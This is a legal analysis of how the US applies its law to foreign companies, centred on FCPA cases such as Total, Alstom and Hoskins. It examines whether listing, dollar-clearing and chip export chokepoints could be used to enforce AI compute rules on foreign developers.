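# Using US chokepoints to enforce AI chip and compute rules on foreign developers: the precedent of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act

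## What is extraterritorial enforcement, and which US laws are involved?

Extraterritorial jurisdiction is a state's claim to apply its law to conduct or persons outside its territory. The United States claims it in many fields, including antitrust, securities fraud, sanctions, export control and foreign bribery. It can often enforce the claim because foreign companies depend on things it controls, such as its stock exchanges, the banks that clear dollars and the technology in advanced computer chips. A chokepoint is a good, service or network that one state can control and that foreign firms find hard to replace. US authorities used a stock listing and a New York bank to penalise the French oil company Total for bribing an Iranian official. Whether they could enforce rules on artificial intelligence against foreign developers by similar means depends partly on law and partly on who sells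 what to whom.

### Making law and enforcing it

International lawyers separate the power to make law for conduct abroad from the power to enforce it there. The Restatement (Fourth) of US foreign relations law, the American Law Institute's influential 2018 summary, calls these jurisdiction to prescribe and jurisdiction to enforce. (Its third category, jurisdiction to adjudicate, matters mostly in private lawsuits.) The categories exist because different rules apply to each, as Ryngaert (2021) notes in *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction*.

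The classic authority is the *Lotus* case. A French steamer collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas, and Turkey prosecuted the French officer on watch over France's objection. In 1927 the Permanent Court of International Justice held that states have wide discretion to apply their laws to conduct abroad. It was much stricter on enforcement, holding that without a rule permitting it, a state "may not exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State". Ryngaert explains in *International jurisdiction law* that enforcement here includes arresting a fugitive, seizing evidence or inspecting a facility.

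So Congress might forbid a company in Shenzhen to train a certain kind of AI model, if it had an accepted ground for doing so, but US inspectors could not enter the company's data center to check without China's consent. Without China's help, US officials could enforce the ban only through actions at home, such as seizing the company's US assets, arresting its executives when they visit, stopping a shipment, or giving orders to a US bank or supplier.

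States have claimed less freedom to make laws that apply abroad than the *Lotus* judgment allows. In practice they look for a recognised ground, and four of these are relevant here.

A state may regulate what happens on its territory. In criminal law, it is usually enough that one element of the offence took place there. Jurisdiction is harder to justify when the link to the territory is slight, such as an email that passes through a local server or a payment that clears through a local bank. A link that brings a foreign firm or its conduct under US law is called a jurisdictional hook. Ryngaert finds the weakest hooks problematic because people cannot foresee that the law will apply to them, though he concedes that other governments have hardly protested.

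A state may regulate its citizens and companies abroad on the basis of **nationality**. US sanctions rules go further and cover some foreign subsidiaries of American parents. The European Community protested this kind of reach in 1982, but the United States kept the practice.

**Effects.** Under the Restatement (Fourth), a state may regulate foreign conduct that has a "substantial effect" within its territory (reprinted on the open casebook page H2O's *Chua Han Mow v. United States*). Antitrust is the usual example. An export cartel may enrich its home country while raising prices in the country that buys from it, and the two governments will then disagree over whether to punish it. The United States and Europe clashed many times over such cases in the later twentieth century.

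**Protection of the state.** A state may act against foreign conduct that threatens its security or basic functions, such as espionage or counterfeiting its currency. This is probably the ground closest to export control. It is also the loosest, because governments largely define their own security. China relied on it to defend the 2020 Hong Kong security law, which, read literally, covers foreigners who criticise Beijing's Hong Kong policy from abroad. Trade law provides a modest check, since a World Trade Organization panel ruled in 2019 that a government must explain its security interests well enough to show that they are genuine.

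The Restatement (Fourth) bases all of these on a single test, a "genuine connection" between the state and what it regulates. It does not define the term, which Ryngaert regrets, and states seldom invoke the test against one another. A government that dislikes an American rule therefore has a respectable legal argument but no obvious forum where it could win.

### The US presumption against extraterritorial reach

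American courts instead start by asking what Congress meant. They presume that a federal statute applies only within the United States unless Congress clearly indicated otherwise. The modern version of this presumption comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Morrison et al. v. National Australia Bank* (2010). Foreign investors had bought the bank's shares in Australia and sued in the United States under section 10(b), the main US ban on securities fraud. The Court found no clear indication that section 10(b) applied abroad. The investors argued that their case was domestic anyway, since the alleged deception took place in Florida. The Court disagreed because the provision's "focus" was the purchase and sale of securities, and the purchases had happened in Australia.

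Congress soon changed part of this. The Dodd-Frank Act authorised the US government and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator, to sue over foreign transactions, according to the University of Virginia commentary *Morrison v. Nat'l Australia Bank Ltd*. The Act did not give private investors the same right.

In *RJR Nabisco v. European Community* (2016) the Court turned *Morrison* into a general test with two steps:

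1. The court looks for a clear, affirmative indication that the statute applies abroad. If it finds one, the statute applies as far as Congress provided, and the inquiry ends.
2. If it finds none, the court identifies the statute's focus. The case may go ahead only if the conduct relevant to that focus occurred in the United States.

Different provisions of the same statute can have different geographical limits. The European Community and 26 of its member states sued the cigarette maker RJR Nabisco under the federal racketeering law, accusing it of laundering drug money through cigarette purchases. That law doesn't expressly mention foreign conduct, but it builds on a list of other crimes, some of which apply abroad. *The Presumption Against Extraterritoriality in Two Steps* (Dodge, 2016) explains that the Supreme Court unanimously found this a clear enough indication that two of the law's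 prohibitions can also apply abroad. The Court then held, by four votes to three, that private plaintiffs could recover only for injuries suffered in the United States.

A 2023 trademark case, *Abitron v. Hetronic*, tightened the second step. The defendants had put allegedly infringing marks on products abroad, some of which later entered the United States. Five justices held that the second step requires some of the relevant conduct to be domestic, in addition to a domestic focus. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Throwback Thursday* (2026) objects that this may exclude cases Congress wanted to cover, where its concern was harm at home. A statute against harms that foreign AI models cause in the United States would face this problem unless Congress made the statute's foreign reach clear.

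Congress can apply US law to conduct abroad. The presumption against extraterritoriality is a rule for reading statutes and doesn't limit what Congress may enact. A sufficiently clear statute binds US courts even where it conflicts with international law. Officials would have a harder task if they tried to stretch an old statute that doesn't say whether it applies abroad to cover foreign AI developers.

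### The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act in outline

Congress passed the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA) in 1977, after investigations and voluntary disclosures implicated more than three hundred American companies in questionable payments. *A Resource Guide to the U.S. Foreign Corrupt Practices Act*, from the U.S. Department of Justice and the SEC, summarises the law's two parts. The anti-bribery provisions forbid corrupt payments to foreign officials to obtain or retain business, and the accounting provisions require companies to keep accurate books and adequate internal controls. Companies rarely record bribes as bribes, so a company that pays them will often break the accounting rules too.

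The anti-bribery half covers three classes of persons:

- **Issuers**, meaning companies, US or foreign, that have securities registered with the SEC or must file reports with it.
- **Domestic concerns**, meaning US citizens and residents and US businesses.
- **Anyone else** who does something to further a bribe "while in the territory of the United States".

The accounting duties fall on issuers, though individuals and other businesses can also be liable for knowingly falsifying an issuer's books. A foreign company that lists its shares in New York is therefore subject to both the anti-bribery and the accounting provisions. One with no US listing is much less exposed, at least under the Act's text, because prosecutors must show that it acted on US territory or tie it to someone the Act covers.

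The Justice Department and the SEC share enforcement of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, and companies mostly settle. They usually do so through a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors file charges and later drop them if the company pays and meets conditions. Ross (2012) argues in *Using Foreign Relations Law to Limit Extraterritorial Application* that foreign companies are under so much pressure to settle that they accept these agreements even where the law may not cover what they did. Because most cases settle, courts have issued few rulings on how far the Act reaches.

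### Export control in outline

Unlike the FCPA, which imposes duties on people and companies, export controls apply to items and to whoever handles them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, runs the controls on civilian and dual-use goods through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

Whether an export needs a licence depends on the item, its destination, its user and its use. BIS keeps a list of controlled goods, software and technology with technical thresholds, and the most powerful AI chips are on it. A chip that may go freely to one country may need a licence for another. Among the groups of countries singled out in the rules is Country Group D:5, which covers countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The Entity List names foreign parties to whom nobody may supply controlled items without a licence. Some uses, such as work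 on weapons of mass destruction, can trigger a licence requirement even for otherwise ordinary goods. If any of these factors creates a requirement and no exception applies, the exporter must ask BIS for a licence, and BIS may grant it, refuse it or attach conditions.

American-made goods, including chips, remain subject to the EAR wherever they are, so a distributor in Singapore who wants to resell such a chip to China has to ask the same questions as an exporter in California. Under the foreign direct product rule, the EAR also cover certain goods that foreign factories make with US technology or equipment.

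It is hard to say which accepted ground of jurisdiction supports this, because goods as such have no nationality in international law. Protection of the state seems the closest fit. Ryngaert writes that most observers would apply that ground to security regulations as well as crimes.

### Why AI depends on chips

Training a large AI model means repeatedly adjusting billions of numerical settings using an enormous body of data. The work is nearly all arithmetic, and the processing power it takes is called compute. A data-center chip of the generation Nvidia introduced in 2022 can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and perhaps 40 percent of that in real use. At that lower rate, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take one chip close to 8,000 years. Thirty thousand chips working together would take a little over three months. Newer chips are faster, but developers have used the extra speed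 to train larger models.

Regulators have taken an interest in hardware because it is easier to control than other inputs to AI. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) points out that data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy and share, whereas chips are physical objects that a supplier can count and withhold. Large clusters of chips also use enough electricity to be noticed, and a few firms dominate several steps in making them. The paper warns that some specialised models could be dangerous while needing little compute, and that better algorithms and hardware would weaken controls over time.

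American firms control only some of those steps. Nvidia, AMD and Google design leading AI chips, and the American companies Synopsys and Cadence sell much of the software that chip designers use. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print their finest patterns. But TSMC's factories also rely on equipment from the American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, which gives the US government leverage over production in Taiwan. Amazon, Microsoft and Google run the largest cloud businesses outside China. Their customers rent chips by remote access, which means using them over a network without taking possession. China has its own suppliers, notably Huawei for chips and Alibaba for cloud services, so these foreign suppliers are hard to replace only to a degree, and that may change.

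### Three ways a chokepoint works

American officials can use a chokepoint in three ways, and the difference lies in who owes the legal duty.

US laws can make a foreign firm itself liable. JGC, a Japanese engineering company that was not an issuer under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, belonged to a joint venture that bribed Nigerian officials. The Justice Department based its jurisdiction on JGC's partnership with a Houston company and on $39.8 million that had passed through a New York bank account on its way from Amsterdam to Switzerland. Ross recounts that JGC at first refused to cooperate because it thought the United States had no jurisdiction. In 2011 it signed a deferred prosecution agreement and agreed to pay $218.8 million. No court in that case tested the theory that the bank transfers gave the United States jurisdiction. Slawotsky's *U.S. Extraterritorial Jurisdiction in an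 Age of International Economic Strategic Competition* said in 2021 that no court had yet ruled on it.

Export controls can let US law follow a product. In 2020 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its licence requirement to Huawei-designed chips that foreign factories made with US equipment. The duty to get a licence fell on the manufacturer, and Huawei lost the chips when TSMC stopped taking its new orders. The rule applied even if Huawei had no US listing or dollar account and had done nothing on American soil.

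They can also require an intermediary to refuse, check or report on a customer. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US investigators with a valid order can compel a communications or cloud provider within US jurisdiction to hand over data it controls, even if the data is stored abroad. The customer need not have broken any US law. Ryngaert considers it unsettled whether such orders respect the ban on enforcing law in another state's territory, since they bind a company at home but the evidence comes from abroad.

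## How did US anti-bribery law reach the French oil company Total?

On 29 May 2013, Total agreed to pay US authorities $398.2 million over bribes to an Iranian official. Total had paid the bribes, mostly through Swiss banks, to win business in Iran. US law applied because Total's shares were listed in New York and because $500,000 of the bribe money came from a New York bank account.

### The bribes and the settlement

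This account comes from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Information* (2013), a charging document that prosecutors file without a grand jury indictment. In 1995 Total wanted to return to the Iranian market by developing the Sirri A and E oil and gas fields in the Persian Gulf. The state-owned National Iranian Oil Company awarded the development contracts. That May, Total began negotiating with the chairman of a separate state-owned engineering company, who offered to use his influence to help Total get the contract. Total would pay for his help through a sham consulting agreement with an employee of a Swiss private bank, whom the chairman chose as the intermediary.

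Total's Bermuda subsidiary, Total International, signed the agreement on 10 July 1995. The subsidiary promised $6 million within 45 days of Total winning the contract, $500,000 for expenses, a $25 million fee in instalments, and further sums that depended on development costs and oil sales. On the same day it wired the $500,000 from its account at Bankers Trust in New York to a bank in Geneva. Total won the Sirri contract that month.

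Two years later Total made similar payments, through a company in the British Virgin Islands, to get into South Pars, the world's largest gas field. It won a 40 percent interest in two phases of the project. Altogether it paid about $16 million through the banker and $44 million through the company, with the last payment in November 2004, and recorded the payments as "business development expenses".

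Total settled with two US agencies. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2013) set a penalty of $245.2 million. Under the federal sentencing guidelines, the base fine was the $147 million benefit from the bribes. Total's size and the involvement of senior people raised its culpability score, and its cooperation lowered the score slightly. The resulting range was $235.2 million to $470.4 million, so Total paid close to the minimum. Prosecutors noted that much of the evidence was old and that France was investigating the same conduct.

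The SEC separately ordered Total to give up $153 million in profits and interest. The combined sum was the fourth largest in FCPA history (Colwell, *Oil and Gas Giant Total S.A. Pays Fourth Highest Penalty In FCPA*, 2013). Total's finance chief called such settlements "customary in the United States" (ICIS, *Total to pay nearly $400m in alleged Iran bribery case*, 2013).

### How the listing made Total an issuer

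Shares in foreign companies often trade in New York as American depositary shares (ADSs), which represent ordinary shares held by a bank. Total had registered its ADSs with the SEC, and they traded on the New York Stock Exchange. That was enough to make the company an issuer under the FCPA, even though the listing had nothing to do with Iran.

American investors can also buy some foreign shares through ADRs that don't make the company an issuer. Duane Morris' *The Rise Of Multinational FCPA Criminal Prosecutions* (2013) advised foreign companies to find out which type of ADR they had.

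### Why the bribery charge also needed the wire

Being an issuer did not by itself make Total's bribes a US crime. Under section 78dd-1 of the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, prosecutors have to show that an issuer, or someone acting for it:

1. used the mails or "any means or instrumentality of interstate commerce";
2. did so corruptly, to further an offer, promise or payment of something of value;
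3. meant the payment for a foreign official, or paid someone else knowing that an official would get some of it;
4. wanted to influence the official's decisions, gain an improper advantage or have him use his influence with his government; and
5. did all this to obtain or retain business.

Most of this clearly applied to Total. The Act covers payments made through intermediaries and payments to officials for their influence over contracts that others award. Prosecutors treated the chairman as a foreign official because the Iranian government owned more than 90 percent of his company and controlled it.

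Only the interstate commerce requirement called for a link to the United States beyond the listing. Interstate commerce includes commerce and communication between a US state and a foreign country. Official guidance quoted in *Foreign Corrupt Practices Act Overview* counts a phone call or email that merely passes through the United States. It also counts a wire transfer to or from a US bank, so a transfer from New York to Geneva clearly qualifies.

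The New York wire was the only payment in the charging document with any stated connection to the United States. The document lists seven other transfers, worth about 37 million Swiss francs in all. Six went from Zurich to Geneva and one from Paris to Singapore. The wire was less than 1 percent of the $60 million, but the statute sets no minimum.

The money came from the account of Total's Bermuda subsidiary, which was not the issuer. Prosecutors therefore alleged that Total itself had submitted the payment request on the day of the wire transfer. In the settlement, Total accepted responsibility for its subsidiaries' actions.

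### What prosecutors actually charged

In Count 1, prosecutors charged Total with conspiracy to violate section 78dd-1, not with bribery itself. They therefore had to allege an agreement to commit the crime and at least one act by a conspirator to carry it out. The French engineering company Technip had faced a separate count under 78dd-1 in its settlement with the U.S. Department of Justice (2010).

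The age of the case may explain the difference. Federal prosecutors generally have five years to bring charges, and the New York wire was almost eighteen years old. A conspiracy lasts until the final act that furthers it, so this charge could join the 1995 wire to a payment made in November 2004. (Even that payment was more than eight years old, so prosecutors presumably had some extension of the deadline, perhaps with Total's consent.)

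The other two counts concerned Total's accounts. Count 2 alleged that Total had knowingly falsified its books by recording bribes as business expenses and treating the consulting agreements as genuine. Count 3 alleged that it had knowingly failed to maintain adequate internal controls. For example, it had not checked the people it was paying and had no proper system for approving consultants.

These duties come from section 78m(b), which has no interstate commerce requirement. A French company that is an issuer can therefore break this law by keeping false books in France about a payment from Zurich to Geneva.

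| Count | Charge | Main provision | Link to the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Conspiracy to bribe a foreign official | 18 U.S.C. 371, for a planned violation of 15 U.S.C. 78dd-1 | Issuer status and the New York wire |
| 2 | False books and records | 15 U.S.C. 78m(b)(2)(A) and (b)(5) | Issuer status |
| 3 | Inadequate internal controls | 15 U.S.C. 78m(b)(2)(B) and (b)(5) | Issuer status |

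The SEC went further than the prosecutors on bribery. Its civil order covered violations of the anti-bribery provision as well as the accounting rules, according to A&O Shearman.

Duane Morris also lists Total's American subsidiaries and its filings on EDGAR, the SEC's electronic filing system, as US contacts. Neither seems to have mattered for liability. Prosecutors mentioned the subsidiaries but did not allege that they had taken part.

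The EDGAR filings helped justify the choice of court. Under the U.S. Code's *Jurisdiction of offenses and suits* (2024), prosecutors may bring a criminal case in any district where an "act or transaction constituting the violation occurred". Total's filings arrived electronically at an SEC office in Alexandria, Virginia, and prosecutors charged the company in the federal court there. The link to Virginia looks weak for Count 1, the conspiracy charge, since none of the acts listed under it took place there. Total waived any objection to the choice of court, so the court did not need to decide whether the link was sufficient.

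In its agreement with US prosecutors, Total admitted the facts, accepted responsibility under US law, and promised not to contradict either in public. Under its terms, the agreement is not a final adjudication. It is good evidence of what prosecutors could get a large listed company to accept, but much weaker evidence of what a court would have held.

National Law Review's *Total Settlement of Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA) Charges* took the case as a sign that the US government would pursue foreign companies with "minimal U.S. contacts". That phrase fairly describes the wire transfer, but it fits a New York listing less well, because a company seeks a listing for its own benefit and the listing comes with published duties.

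### The same facts without the wire

If the subsidiary had sent the first $500,000 from Zurich, as it did with later payments, counts 2 and 3 would not have been affected, because Total would still have been an issuer with false books.

Count 1 would have been very hard to sustain if the plan had been to move Swiss francs between Swiss banks. Prosecutors only had to prove an agreement to commit a bribery offence and a step towards it, not a completed offence. But the agreement had to be for the offence Congress defined, which includes the use of interstate commerce, and that is hard to find in such a plan. Another American link, such as an email that passed through a US server, might have been enough. The settlement papers allege in general terms that Total used the mails and interstate commerce, but the wire is the only specific example they give.

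Since 1998 the FCPA has had an alternative basis for jurisdiction in cases with no such link, but it wouldn't have covered Total, which was an issuer but not a US company. FindLaw's *SEC and DOJ Issue Guidelines on Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA)* describes this alternative as applying to US companies and persons, who can be liable for bribery even when they act outside the country.

The penalty might have shrunk too. Prosecutors had calculated it under the sentencing guideline for bribery, using the benefit Total gained from the bribes. With only accounting charges left, they would have needed another way to justify so large a penalty. The SEC would also have lost its bribery finding and would have had to connect the $153 million to bad bookkeeping.

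So a listed company could have avoided the bribery charge fairly easily by keeping the payments and messages out of the United States, but that would not have prevented the accounting charges.

### The same facts without the listing

If Total had made the wire transfer but had never registered securities in the United States, neither the two accounting counts nor section 78dd-1 would have applied. Total was not a "domestic concern" either, because it was a French corporation with its headquarters near Paris.

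The remaining provision is section 78dd-3, which covers anyone else who furthers a bribe "while in the territory of the United States". The U.S. Code's *Prohibited foreign trade practices* applies this section to "any other act" there, as well as to use of the mails or interstate commerce. But Congress added the section on 10 November 1998, more than three years after the New York wire, and the US Constitution forbids punishing people under a criminal law passed after the event. The later transfers on the prosecutors' list all started in Zurich or Paris, not in the United States. On the facts prosecutors charged, the United States would therefore have had no FCPA case against Total if the company had not been listed there.

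The question would be closer if the wire had been sent in 1999. The money would have left an account in New York, but the people who ordered the transfer could have been in France or Bermuda. Prosecutors would have had to argue that a company acts "while in the territory" when it causes a New York bank to send money. That argument is contested, and courts have since limited some of the government's other theories about foreign defendants.

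Prosecutors do use section 78dd-3 of the FCPA. In 2024 the commodity trader Gunvor agreed to plead guilty to conspiring to violate it, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2024).

Even a successful case under 78dd-3 would have given the government less enforcement power. Only the Attorney General can bring civil cases under that section, so the SEC would have had no role. The maximum fine for a company is $2 million per violation, although a general federal statute lets courts fine up to twice the gain from a crime.

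All three counts depended on Total's US listing, but only one depended on the wire transfer. An AI law modelled on the issuer provisions would therefore miss any foreign developer that had not registered securities in the United States.

### France's part in the case

US officials still had to supervise a company whose offices and records were mostly in France. The settlement required Total to hire an independent compliance monitor for three years. Total proposed candidates and the Justice Department chose among them. The monitor would review the company every year and recommend changes, and the Department would settle any disagreement. If the Department decided Total had broken the agreement, it could revive the prosecution, in which Total had promised not to contest the facts.

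This gave American prosecutors a good deal of influence over the management of a French company, but they made large concessions to French law to get it. France's "blocking statute" restricts sending commercial information abroad for use in foreign proceedings, and the agreement made Total's duty to cooperate subject to that law. The monitor had to be a French national and would send reports to a French authority, which could pass them on to the US authorities as French law allowed.

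France was also pursuing Total, and on the day of the US settlement, French authorities announced that they had asked for the company, its chief executive Christophe de Margerie and two other people to be sent for trial. The U.S. Department of Justice's *French Oil and Gas Company, Total, S.A., Charged in the United States* called this the first coordinated action by the two countries in a major foreign bribery case. The department also thanked the French authorities for their cooperation.

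The French case took more than five years longer than the US one. De Margerie died in 2014. In December 2018 the Paris criminal court found that Total had improperly paid $30 million to intermediaries between 2000 and 2004 over South Pars, and fined it €500,000, as Willkie's *Paris court hands Total a nominal fine in Iran bribery case* (2018) reports. US authorities had collected roughly 700 times as much. The French case probably excluded earlier payments because France did not make bribing foreign officials a crime until 2000. Prosecutors had also asked for €250 million of Total's profits, but the court refused, partly because key witnesses were unavailable and Total had already paid the United States for the same events.

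## How far can a stock listing or a dollar payment carry US jurisdiction?

Total's case involved both a New York listing and a wire from a New York bank, so it doesn't show how far either one alone can extend US jurisdiction. Alstom, a French maker of power plants and trains, is a better test. It left the New York Stock Exchange in 2004 and tried to keep its consultants' payments away from American banks and dollars. It still pleaded guilty in December 2014 and agreed to pay $772.3 million, then the largest criminal fine in an FCPA case.

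### Alstom and Technip after delisting

Alstom paid consultants about $75 million on projects worth about $4 billion, knowing that they would use some or all of the money for bribes, according to the US Department of Justice's charging document, *United States of America v. Alstom S.A* (2014). Alstom also had an unwritten policy of avoiding, where possible, consultancy deals that would bring it under US jurisdiction. It typically chose consultants from outside the United States and paid them in foreign accounts and in currencies other than the dollar, even if a consultant had to open an offshore account just to receive the money.

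The policy did little to protect the parent company. Prosecutors charged it with keeping false books and having inadequate internal controls, and they listed the policy itself among the control failures. As with Total, these charges depended only on the company being an issuer.

Leaving the exchange helped Alstom more. Both counts against the parent cover roughly 1998 to 2004, and it stopped being an issuer in August 2004. Weinstein, Meyer and colleagues (2014) point out in *Alstom S.A. Pleads Guilty to FCPA Violations* that the bribery allegedly went on until at least 2011. Prosecutors did not charge the parent over those later years, and they did not charge it with bribery for any period.

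They dealt with the bribery through its subsidiaries instead. A&O Shearman's *United States v. Alstom S.A* sets out the basis for each company:

| Company | Link to the United States | Charge | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alstom S.A. (France) | Issuer until August 2004 | False books, inadequate controls | Guilty plea, $772.3 million fine |
| Alstom Power (Connecticut) | US company | Conspiracy to bribe | Deferred prosecution agreement |
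| Alstom Grid (New Jersey) | US company | Conspiracy to bribe | Deferred prosecution agreement |
| Alstom Network Schweiz (Switzerland) | Conspirator | Conspiracy to bribe | Guilty plea, no extra fine |

An American subsidiary is itself a domestic concern, so the parent's delisting made no difference to the two US companies. Alstom Power took part in bids for Indonesian power projects that ran from about 2002 to 2009. Alstom Grid's employees sent false certificates to the US aid agency, which was helping to fund two projects in Egypt.

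Alstom didn't follow its own policy very carefully either. In the Bahamas it hired a US citizen, based in the United States, who sold furniture and leather goods and knew nothing about the power industry. He received about $650,000 and passed roughly half to a board member of the state electricity company in six cheques from his American business, three of which he marked "Commission".

The size of Alstom's fine is poor evidence of how strong the American links were. Weinstein and colleagues list the reasons prosecutors gave for it, including the company's failure to report the bribery, its refusal to cooperate for several years and its earlier misconduct.

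Technip's shares had also stopped trading in New York by the time prosecutors charged it. Its American depositary shares traded there from 2001 to 2007, and it settled in June 2010 for $240 million, plus $98 million to the SEC, according to the US Department of Justice's *Technip S.A. Resolves Foreign Corrupt Practices Act Investigation*. The company bribed Nigerian officials from 1994 to 2004. Jurisdiction depended on whether Technip was an issuer when it paid the bribes, not when prosecutors filed the case.

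Prosecutors could not rely on the listing for the years before 2001. For that period they presumably relied on Technip's conspiracy with Kellogg Brown & Root, its American partner in the joint venture. A&O Shearman's *United States v. Technip S.A* gives both issuer status and conspiracy as the grounds for jurisdiction.

A company that delists stays liable for what it did while listed, until the time limit for charges runs out. For later conduct, prosecutors need some other link to the United States. An AI law based on issuer status would work the same way unless Congress wrote it differently, so a foreign developer could escape future duties by delisting.

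### Dollar payments between foreign banks

Total's wire started from an account in New York, but many dollar payments have a much weaker link to the United States. When a company in Amsterdam sends dollars to someone in Zurich, their banks usually settle the payment through accounts at a US bank, known as a correspondent bank. The money passes briefly through New York, even if neither the payer nor the recipient has dealt with an American.

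US prosecutors have treated a dollar payment through the US banking system as enough for an FCPA case. *The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act* (de la Torre, 2016) notes that their guidance covers wires to or from a US bank and "otherwise using the U.S. banking system".

The theory that a dollar payment creates US jurisdiction is fairly strong against an issuer, because a payment that enters and leaves New York plausibly counts as a use of interstate commerce.

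The case for jurisdiction based on a dollar payment is much weaker against a foreign company with no US listing, because section 78dd-3 covers such a company only if it acts "while in the territory of the United States." The section's history gives prosecutors some support. Congress added it in 1998 to carry out an international anti-bribery convention, and under the convention's official commentary, states should read territorial jurisdiction broadly, without requiring an extensive physical connection. But the words Congress chose most naturally describe where the defendant is, and a Japanese company that orders a payment from Japan is outside the United States even if the money passes through New York.

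Even the settlement with JGC relied on more than bank transfers, because JGC, which belonged to the same joint venture as Technip, also had an American partner.

De la Torre concludes that prosecutors have defined the Act's territorial reach nearly by themselves, because companies almost always settle. He thinks JGC could have won, and that the Constitution's guarantee of due process should bar a case over bribes that had no direct impact on US markets. That limit would leave little of the 1998 amendment, which Congress passed so that American firms would not lose contracts to foreign firms that bribe. De la Torre anticipates this objection and replies mostly with arguments about legitimacy and foreign relations.

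Prosecutors have a stronger basis for jurisdiction under the federal money-laundering law, which expressly applies to foreigners when their conduct "occurs in part in the United States" and involves more than $10,000. Courts generally find the first condition met when a transfer starts or ends in the United States, or when US banks merely clear a payment between foreign banks, according to White & Case's *DOJ Global Corruption Efforts Beyond the FCPA*. The paper adds that by October 2020 courts in the Second Circuit, the federal appeals region that includes New York, had largely upheld this use of the money-laundering and wire fraud laws, though a jury had recently acquitted one foreign defendant.

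A laundering charge needs an underlying crime from a list in the statute. Bribing an official in breach of a foreign country's own law is on the list, so prosecutors can sometimes use a dollar payment in a bribery case that the FCPA doesn't cover. (Sanctions cases also make heavy use of dollar clearing, under different statutes.)

### Foreigners outside the covered classes

Most of the court rulings concern individuals, who face prison and so have more reason than companies to fight. The most important came from the prosecution of Lawrence Hoskins, a British executive at Alstom who worked in Paris on the payroll of its British subsidiary. Prosecutors accused him of approving consultants who bribed Indonesian officials to win a $118 million power-plant contract for Alstom Power, the Connecticut company. He was not American, did not work for Alstom Power and never entered the United States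 while allegedly working on the scheme.

That put him outside the classes of people the FCPA covers, unless he was someone's agent. Prosecutors tried to get around this with the general federal laws on conspiracy and complicity, which punish people for joining in someone else's crime.

In *United States v. Hoskins* (2018), the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit ruled that a person who could not himself commit an offence under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act could not be guilty of it as a conspirator or accomplice. The judges reasoned that Congress had carefully defined who could violate the Act. It was the first appeals court decision on the point. Prosecutors had used conspiracy and accomplice theories in settlements for many years, according to WilmerHale's *Second Circuit Limits Government's Ability to Prosecute Foreign Persons and Companies* (2018).

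One of those settlements was Alstom's own. Alstom Network Schweiz had pleaded guilty in the same Connecticut court four years earlier, apparently on the basis of conspiracy alone. Prosecutors might have found another argument, for example that the Swiss company acted as its parent's agent while the parent was an issuer. The charge would probably fail in that court today if it rested only on conspiracy.

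The 2018 ruling left prosecutors free to argue that Hoskins was an agent of Alstom Power, since the Act covers agents of American companies. They made that argument at trial in 2019, and the jury convicted him on seven FCPA counts and four money-laundering counts. The trial judge then threw out the FCPA convictions, and the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld her decision in *United States v. Hoskins* (2022).

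The dispute was over whether Alstom Power controlled Hoskins, because an agent acts on someone else's behalf and subject to that person's control. Alstom Power made the final decision on which consultants to hire and on what terms, and Hoskins carried out its instructions. But the trial judge found no evidence that it controlled his actions as he did so, and the Alstom Power manager who gave the instructions could not fire him, demote him or change his pay. Under Alstom's internal rules, the American company needed Hoskins's approval for the consulting agreements.

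That is awkward for prosecutors pursuing foreign multinationals, because the head office usually controls the American subsidiary rather than the reverse. Another case could still turn out differently. One judge dissented in part, and Kolodner, Vicens and Saenz (2022), in *Second Circuit Upholds District Court's Rejection of DOJ Attempt*, call the ruling highly fact-intensive.

Hoskins's money-laundering convictions stood, with a 15-month prison sentence. Alstom Power had paid a consultant in Maryland, who sent money on to Indonesia, and the trial judge thought a jury could reasonably find that Hoskins knew the payments would pass through the United States.

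The Hoskins rulings bind federal courts only in New York, Connecticut and Vermont. Elsewhere, the Justice Department and the SEC still maintain that foreigners outside the classes listed in the FCPA can be liable for conspiracy or complicity, and they cite a 2019 decision by a federal trial court in Illinois, according to Winston & Strawn.

A Texas case has not settled the disagreement. Prosecutors there charged Daisy Rafoi, who was in Switzerland, over a bribery scheme involving Venezuela. She had received wire instructions and exchanged emails with co-defendants in the United States or Venezuela, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *District Court Imposes Limits on the Extraterritorial Reach* (2021). The trial judge dismissed the charges in 2021, finding that prosecutors had not shown she was an agent of a domestic concern and that the FCPA did not otherwise cover a foreigner who acted entirely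 abroad.

The Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, reversed the trial judge in February 2023. Steptoe's *Fifth Circuit's Ruling in United States v. Rafoi* explains that the court held that whether a statute applies to acts abroad is a question for trial, not a reason to refuse to hear the case. The court treated the question of whether someone is an agent the same way, according to the law firm Calfee. Willkie reports that the court also held that the word "agent" is not unconstitutionally vague and that the money-laundering law does not require the defendant to have been in the United States.

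The court did not decide whether Rafoi was an agent or whether to follow the Second Circuit on conspiracy. Under its ruling, a foreign defendant in Texas may have to go through a whole trial before learning whether the Act applies, which is another reason to settle.

### Presence on US soil and emails through US servers

The few courts that have interpreted the phrase "while in the territory" have read it strictly. In 2011 a federal judge in Washington dismissed FCPA charges against Pankesh Patel, a British director of a British company with no US listing. Patel had mailed an agreement connected with the bribe from the United Kingdom to the United States. De la Torre recounts that the judge found this insufficient because the act itself had to take place on US territory.

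The trial judge in Hoskins's case took a similar view in 2015. She asked whether he had acted while "physically present" in the United States, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *Hoskins Second Circuit Rejects Conspiracy Under FCPA*.

If that is right, the correspondent-bank theory is doubtful against unlisted companies, because ordering a payment from abroad looks a lot like posting a letter from abroad. But these are trial court rulings about individuals, and other judges need not follow them. A company's location is also harder to determine than a person's, since a company can act only through people.

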